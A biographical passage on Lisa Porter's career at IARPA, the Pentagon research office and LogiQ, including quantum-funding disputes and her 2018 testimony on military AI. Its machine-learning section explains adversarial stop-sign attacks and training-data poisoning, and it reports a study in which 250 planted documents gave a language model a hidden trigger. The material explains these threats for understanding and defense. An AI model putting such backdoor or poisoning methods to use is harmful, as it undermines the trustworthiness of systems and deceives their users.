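IARPA's *Our Programs* describes several more programs that started under Porter. Babel, from 2011, developed speech recognition that could quickly learn a new language, including languages with little existing software, such as Pashto and Igbo. Its recordings were its most lasting product, and agencies were still asking for them years after it closed. Open Source Indicators, also from 2011, looked for early signs of events in public data. One of its teams was the first to notify US health officials of the West African Ebola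 outbreak that began in 2014. HFGeo, a third program from 2011, improved methods for locating high-frequency radio transmitters.

Two programs date from 2012, the year she left. Sirius tested whether computer games and other virtual environments could train people to overcome cognitive biases, and IARPA says others have adopted the program's results in more than 20 cases. Great Horned Owl developed a quiet electric drone that generates its power from gasoline or diesel, and DARPA later followed up on that work.

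A biometrics program called BEST tried to identify people by their physical features when they were not posing under controlled conditions. IARPA's better-known face recognition program, Janus, began in 2014 under a later director.

Program managers proposed and ran the work, and their successors often finished it, so Porter can't be credited with all these results. But she partly chose the programs, since she told prospective managers that she would give them the opportunity if they could convince her.

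### Quantum computing and the dispute with NIST

Porter's own decisions are easier to see in quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, but small disturbances destroy that state. Blakestad (2016), in *Quantum Computing Research at IARPA*, lists three early programs, each with its own manager. The first, from 2009, aimed to make superconducting qubits hold their state ten times longer. The second, from 2010, worked on operating several qubits close together, and the third, from 2012, on reducing the resources a useful calculation would need.

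In 2009, IARPA stopped paying for quantum research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory. The cut affected David Wineland, whose group led the world in computing with trapped ions, and William Phillips, who already had a Nobel Prize. The stated reason was that IARPA did not want to fund other agencies' work. The physicist Dave Bacon (2009) called the decision "stark raving crazy" in *IARPA Withdraws Funding From Major NIST Quantum Computing Groups*. Critics also protested in a letter to John Holdren, the White House science adviser.

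Readers argued about it under Bacon's post. One defended Porter, saying that federally funded research centers may not compete with companies that can do the same work. Another pointed out that NIST is an agency, not such a center. Several said the purchasing rules allow exceptions where a government laboratory has abilities nobody else can offer, and Wineland's group had a strong case for one. NIST reported that three science magazines picked its work among the top stories of 2009. One reader said Porter had told *Nature* that she expected total unclassified funding for the field to rise.

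The rule fit her preference for open competition, but because of it IARPA seems to have temporarily lost one of the best teams in the field. IARPA lists Wineland as a researcher on its 2010 program for operating several qubits together. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2012, and IARPA now counts that prize, in *About Us*, among the achievements of the quantum work it funded. This gives IARPA generous credit, since many other agencies had supported his research.

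Jonathan Dowling (2017) wrote in *The Future Quantum Internet Will Have "Made In China" Stamped All Over It* that in 2010 IARPA rejected his team's proposal to continue its work on optical quantum computing, which uses light, and funded nobody else in the field. He did not blame Porter by name, but he called this "a bit hasty" because a future quantum network would need small optical processors to relay signals over long distances. He admitted that an optical quantum computer was a long shot, though he said the same of every other type.

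### The Los Alamos satellite

A more serious charge is that Porter canceled an American quantum communications satellite in 2009, nine months before launch. People who repeat it cite a May 2013 article in the *Santa Fe New Mexican* about a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

The team worked on quantum key distribution, in which two parties use single particles of light to agree on a secret key. Anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them, causing errors that the two parties can detect. Optical fiber absorbs too much of the light over long distances, while a beam from a satellite passes through only a few kilometers of dense air. Nordholt, Hughes and colleagues had written about links through open air in *Present and Future Free-Space Quantum Key Distribution* years before the cancellation.

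An anonymous commenter on Bacon's post gave the charge some support, writing that a large Los Alamos project on quantum keys had recently lost its IARPA funding. The commenter attributed this to the new director's view that IARPA should not fund federal research laboratories, but did not mention a satellite or a launch date. Neither Porter nor IARPA seems to have replied publicly, so the figure of nine months remains unconfirmed. If the commenter was right about the reason, Porter stopped the work because of who was doing it, and we cannot tell what she thought of the technology.

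China launched a quantum communications satellite, Micius, in 2016. Dowling told Enterprise Orbit (2017) that he had spent six years urging defense officials to act, and that they began listening only when the Chinese launched something. If the Los Alamos satellite really was nine months from launch, it could have flown about six years before Micius.

### Resignation and awards

Porter resigned in the spring of 2012 and left in May. Director of National Intelligence James Clapper told *Wired* that her hallmark was bringing top scientific thinkers together to solve hard problems. He said in ODNI's *DNI Clapper Names New IARPA Director* that her successor, Peter Highnam, would maintain "the high bar for technical excellence and relevance to mission" she had set. Highnam had run Incisive Analysis under her since 2009, so the change was unlikely to disrupt her system.

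She received the National Intelligence Distinguished Service Medal in 2012 and a Presidential Meritorious Rank Award in 2013. As of 2026, IARPA still runs time-limited programs under managers on fixed terms, and has started about 90 of them. Russell Miller has been its director since December 2025.

### Teledyne and In-Q-Tel

In August 2012, Teledyne Technologies announced that Porter had joined as a senior vice president and head of Teledyne Scientific & Imaging. The subsidiary does contract research in electronics and materials, and makes infrared detectors, including the near-infrared ones on the James Webb Space Telescope. Companies like it bid for government research programs. Her public biographies list the post but no project that she started or directed there.

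She then moved to In-Q-Tel as executive vice president and director of IQT Labs. In-Q-Tel dates from 1999 and originally served the CIA. Porter had met its staff in her first months at IARPA, and told Adee that their work was high-risk but near-term and could complement hers.

IQT Labs carries out its own technical projects alongside In-Q-Tel's investments. In 2016, one of its groups, CosmiQ Works, helped start SpaceNet, a public collection of labeled satellite images for training software to recognize buildings and roads. Porter's role in SpaceNet is not on record. She was still at In-Q-Tel in March 2018, when the White House nominated her for a post at the Pentagon.

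## The Pentagon research office and LogiQ, from 2018

At the Pentagon, Porter worked for Griffin again, in an office only months old. Previously, one under secretary of defense had been responsible both for developing new technology and for buying and maintaining weapons. Congress split the job between an under secretary for research and engineering and another for acquisition and sustainment, and the change took effect in February 2018. Thropp (2021), in *Senate Confirms Heidi Shyu as DoD's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering*, traces the research post to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017.

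Nobody had held the research title since 1986, according to *Former NASA Administrator Mike Griffin Picked for New Defense Research and Engineering* (Thomas, 2017). Griffin's task was to make the Defense Department's science and technology work more innovative and more tolerant of risk.

The Senate confirmed Griffin on February 15, 2018, and the White House picked Porter as his deputy in March, as Nextgov's *White House names deputy undersecretary for DOD R&E* (2018) reported. Her confirmation hearing was on May 10. The Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2018) shows that the Senate confirmed her 98 to 1 on September 27, with Rand Paul of Kentucky voting against. She started that fall.

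Her official biography at the time, the Department of Defense's *Dr. Lisa J. Porter*, lists DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the department's laboratories among the organizations she and Griffin oversaw. They also oversaw two smaller offices: the Defense Innovation Unit, which looks for commercial technology the military can use, and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing technology.

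### Prototypes and the valley of death

Many inventions work in the laboratory but never reach the troops. Defense officials call this the "valley of death". Porter (2018), in *Statement of Lisa J. Porter*, told the Senate that the problem was not new or unique to government. She proposed building prototypes early, testing them with the people who would use them, and stopping work on the ones that failed.

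In her written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Porter partly blamed a failure to account honestly for risk. A device may work alone and still fail once engineers build it into a larger system, or it may be too heavy or too delicate for a soldier to carry. She wanted the department to find such problems before committing to a full acquisition program.

One way to do so is competitive prototyping, in which two or more companies build and test rival designs before the department chooses. This can reveal technical problems and show whether the cost estimates are realistic. But the department has to pay for at least two designs at the start, in return for savings that may come years later. Porter admitted that this was hard to argue for, and recommended the method mainly where several designs deserved a trial or the benefit was clear.

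She also described a problem with technical data, which the government needs if it wants another company to make spare parts or take over a failed project. The government can bargain best before it signs a contract, but it often does not yet know which data it will need. Porter's solution was to negotiate options during the competition, fixing the terms early so that the department could buy the data later if it needed them.

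Porter's support for prototypes was a change of emphasis from NASA, where she had cut back on demonstrations. The positions are compatible because the Pentagon had far more money than NASA and had to field weapons itself.

The senators on the Armed Services Committee mostly wanted to hear about speed. Porter told them that "risk aversion and innovation cannot coexist," according to the transcript, *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2018). Angus King of Maine asked what she would do about risk aversion. She said the department's leaders had to make clear that they would not punish failure, and that her office would run experiments regularly. King replied that she would also have to deal with long application forms and a backlog of 900,000 security clearances. His point was fair, because tolerating failure does not help a small company that has given up on the paperwork.

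Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts worried that separating research from acquisition would widen the "valley of death" between research and fielded technology. Porter promised to build a strong relationship with the acquisition office. Her intention was reasonable, but the result would still depend on goodwill between two new offices.

### Basic research and openness

Porter said she would judge basic research by the people and organizations doing it, the quality of their work, and how far it fed into applied research and new technology. She did not yet know whether any area was underfunded, but she noted that China was investing heavily in basic research because it understood how much the United States had gained from it.

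The committee asked how the Pentagon could keep university research open without helping its rivals. Porter answered that other scientists have to see the work to "separate brilliant ideas from those that are flawed", so closing it off too early would make the research worse. As a technology matured, she said, the department could decide whether to classify it or some of its uses. She added that the United States had to turn published results into working systems faster than its adversaries did.

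The last condition is the weak part of her answer. Rivals can read the same papers, so openness favors whichever country applies the results first, and Porter wrote elsewhere in the same document that the Pentagon's process for applying them had "a long way to go". She was more guarded in December, when she reminded a House subcommittee of China's Thousand Talents Program, which recruited scientists. She said its goal was to facilitate both legal and illicit transfers of American technology and know-how.

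Asked about working with NIST, Porter called its quantum results "among the world-leading results," mentioned its scientists' Nobel Prizes, and said she would encourage defense researchers to collaborate with them. Her answer is surprising because IARPA had stopped paying for quantum research at NIST in 2009, while she was there. It supports the critics' view of how good the NIST groups were.

### Commercial technology

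Porter's experience at In-Q-Tel shaped her answers on start-ups. She advised the government to use a "light touch" by paying for small changes to a product the company already planned to sell and leaving the business plan alone. This works where military and commercial needs overlap, as in data analysis or computer security, but not for everything. Most start-ups also fail. An investor can accept this because one huge success pays for the failures, but a military program that depends on a failed company may have no replacement.

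She similarly argued that the Pentagon should use the large commercial investments in machine learning, but that the government would still need to do some artificial intelligence development itself. Her reasons were that trust was hard to achieve and that classified applications would often need classified training data. She also wanted to rely heavily on commercial work for robots, except in some missions that required a high level of trust. She said the department should keep using commercial drones while continuing to contribute its own technology.

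She took the same approach to microelectronics. The department would buy commercial processors and press manufacturers for better security. Where it needed special features, such as radiation resistance, it could have the chips made in trusted factories.

### Hypersonics and the modernization priorities

When Joni Ernst of Iowa asked for her top investment priority, Porter agreed that hypersonics was "at the top of the list". She had funded a lot of hypersonics research at NASA, but now she was worried about weapons. A weapon flying at five times the speed of sound covers about a mile per second, so it could reach an aircraft carrier 1,500 miles away in 25 minutes.

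Long-range ballistic missiles are faster than hypersonic weapons, but they follow a fairly predictable arc. Hypersonic weapons can maneuver, and they fly lower, so ground or ship radar detects them later. Porter told the committee that American forces would not see such a weapon coming in time, and would have trouble shooting it down if they did. She thought Russia and China probably knew more about the technology than the United States, though she said she had not seen all the intelligence.

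Hypersonics was one of eleven modernization priorities by 2020. The others were artificial intelligence, autonomy, biotechnology, cyber, directed energy (such as lasers), microelectronics, quantum science, space, 5G wireless networks, and networked command and communications. In *Statement of Michael D Griffin*, Griffin (2019) presented modernization as a response to adversaries making "dogged investments to outpace us".

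Porter helped Griffin set these priorities, but her part is hard to separate from his because they shared responsibility for the whole office and wrote to their staff jointly. Her own views are clearest on artificial intelligence, because she testified about it without him.

### Machine learning in 2018

On December 11, 2018, Porter appeared before a House subcommittee with Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Deasy was setting up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which would apply existing AI across the military, while Porter's office handled research. Most of the discussion was about machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules people have written.

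In *Department Of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structures, Investments, And Applications* (2018), Porter acknowledged artificial intelligence's success in recognizing faces and voices, but complained of "hype and confusion". She wrote that the systems of the time were narrow and brittle, and could not explain what they did.

She began with how to measure performance. Commercial image searches are usually designed for precision, which means that nearly every picture they return is correct. A military analyst looking for missile launchers may care more about recall, the share of all the launchers that the system finds. A system designed for precision can therefore serve the analyst poorly even when it works as intended. Suppose a set of images contains ten launchers. A system that flags five objects, all of them launchers, has perfect precision but misses half the launchers. One that flags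 twenty objects, including all ten launchers, is wrong half the time but may still be the better choice.

The next problem was training data. Much of the progress in image recognition came from a collection of about 15 million labeled pictures assembled under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The labeling took two years and more than 50,000 workers in 167 countries. Programs trained on those pictures did very well on similar ones and much worse on satellite images. From above, a truck appears as a small rectangle, and a program trained on street-level photographs has learned little that helps identify it.

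Porter's third concern was deliberate deception. She told the subcommittee that a Berkeley team had put tape on stop signs, and that an AI system then read them as 45 mph speed limit signs (transcript, House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, 2019).

A simplified version of such a system shows why this can happen. The program uses the brightness of every pixel to calculate a score for each possible label, then picks the label with the highest score. Suppose "stop" scores 1 point higher than "speed limit" in a picture of 10,000 pixels. Tape covers 500 of them and changes the brightness of each by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each unit of change in a pixel shifts the scores by 0.01 points in favor of "speed limit", the total shift is 500 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 1.5 points, and the program picks "speed limit" instead.

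A person still sees a red octagon with a word on it. But training rewards the program only for labeling its examples correctly, so it need not rely on the features that people use. An attacker who knows which pixels matter can place the tape where it most affects the label. Real systems combine the pixels in more complicated ways, but many small changes can still add up.

An enemy could also interfere earlier, by tampering with the training data so that the AI program learned the wrong thing. Porter said the military therefore had to consider the security of the whole system that the program was part of, including its data storage.

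Her description fits 2018, when most systems did a single task. Today's general-purpose models are far less narrow, but they can still learn from tampered data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on much more text. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment did not show whether more dangerous behavior would be as easy to plant.

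### What the Pentagon was doing about it

DARPA had announced AI Next, a five-year, $2 billion campaign, and defending against deception was one of its main subjects. Porter considered about $400 million a year reasonable. Another DARPA program tried to make systems that could explain their results without performing worse.

She was proudest of the AI Exploration program, which paid researchers within 90 days of announcing a topic. That schedule was a more concrete answer to King's question about speed than the one she had given him in May. The program made 16 awards of about $1 million each in its first round, for work on building the laws of physics into machine learning so that it would need less data and break less easily.

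Porter expected companies to solve some of the problems themselves, because a film service also loses money if its recommendations make no sense. The Defense Innovation Unit could test their solutions, and Deasy's center could then spread them through the military. The two were already doing this with software that predicts when aircraft need maintenance. A supplier to commercial airlines had started with a six-month trial on the E-3 Sentry, a radar plane, and the next step was to extend the method to other aircraft and the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle.

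She hoped systems would eventually reason somewhat as people do and advise soldiers who had little time to decide, though she expected "many false starts".

The subcommittee's chairwoman, Elise Stefanik, asked whether the United States was falling behind China. Porter said it was ahead but in danger of losing its lead. In May she had told senators she feared rivals were getting ahead in several fields, including AI. In December she cited the strength of American universities, along with those of Britain and Canada, and decades of government funding as evidence of the American lead. These are good evidence of a lead in research, but they do not show which country's military was making better use of AI.

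### The Strategic Capabilities Office

The sharpest dispute over the research office was about the Strategic Capabilities Office. At Porter's confirmation hearing, Warren mentioned reports that the Pentagon might disband it and asked whether the department should maintain and strengthen it. Porter said yes, calling it "a perfect complement to what DARPA does".

In June 2019, Griffin decided to move the office into DARPA. He told the office's director, Chris Shank, about the transfer and asked him to resign, according to Breaking Defense's *Top DoD Official Shank Resigns; SCO Moving To DARPA* (2019). Shank agreed, saying that his integrity and his belief in the office's mission mattered more to him than his long friendship with Griffin. Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, had already added language to a bill calling for more study of the move.

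Griffin told reporters that the transfer would let him manage the office "efficiently without adding a whole new superstructure", C4ISRNET reported. His critics could reply that the two organizations do different work. DARPA develops technology for future wars, while the Strategic Capabilities Office deals with current needs. Porter's testimony could support either side, because complementary organizations might work well under the same management, but one of them might also lose its purpose.

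The argument soon widened to Griffin's management. Fred Kennedy, the first director of the new Space Development Agency, left within days of Shank's departure. Bertuca, Doubleday and Sherman (2019), in *'Smartest guy in the room'*, reported that key lawmakers were examining Griffin's behavior. More than a dozen current and former officials told them the departures fit a pattern of turf fights and abrasive conduct. These complaints were about Griffin and are not evidence of how Porter treated people. A later version of Porter's official biography, the Department of Defense's *Lisa Porter*, no longer lists the Strategic Capabilities Office among the organizations she and Griffin oversaw.

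### Resignation and LogiQ

On June 23, 2020, Griffin and Porter told their staff by email that they would both leave on July 10 to pursue a private-sector opportunity together. Sherman (2020) published the email in *Griffin to step down*. As was their practice, it came from Griffin's account "but equally from both of us". Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the Missile Defense Agency's director, told Reuters that they were setting up their own company.

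The Washington Times (2020) reported that the resignations followed growing criticism of the office in Congress, and that two other senior defense officials had left within the past week. The timing does not prove that the criticism made them resign, and they later started a business. Defense Secretary Mark Esper praised their "legacy of excellence" and said they had advanced critical work on the modernization priorities. Porter had held the post for less than two years.

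Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, took over Griffin's job on an acting basis. The AIP reported that he was 33 and had no defense experience, and that the office's research, development and testing portfolio was more than $100 billion. The Senate confirmed a permanent successor, Heidi Shyu, in July 2021.

By the time Kratsios took over, Griffin and Porter had registered their company, LogiQ, which is unrelated to an e-commerce business of the same name. Their company offers management, scientific and technical consulting, and The Org's *Lisa J. Porter* lists her as co-founder and co-president. She joined Riverside Research's board in 2020.
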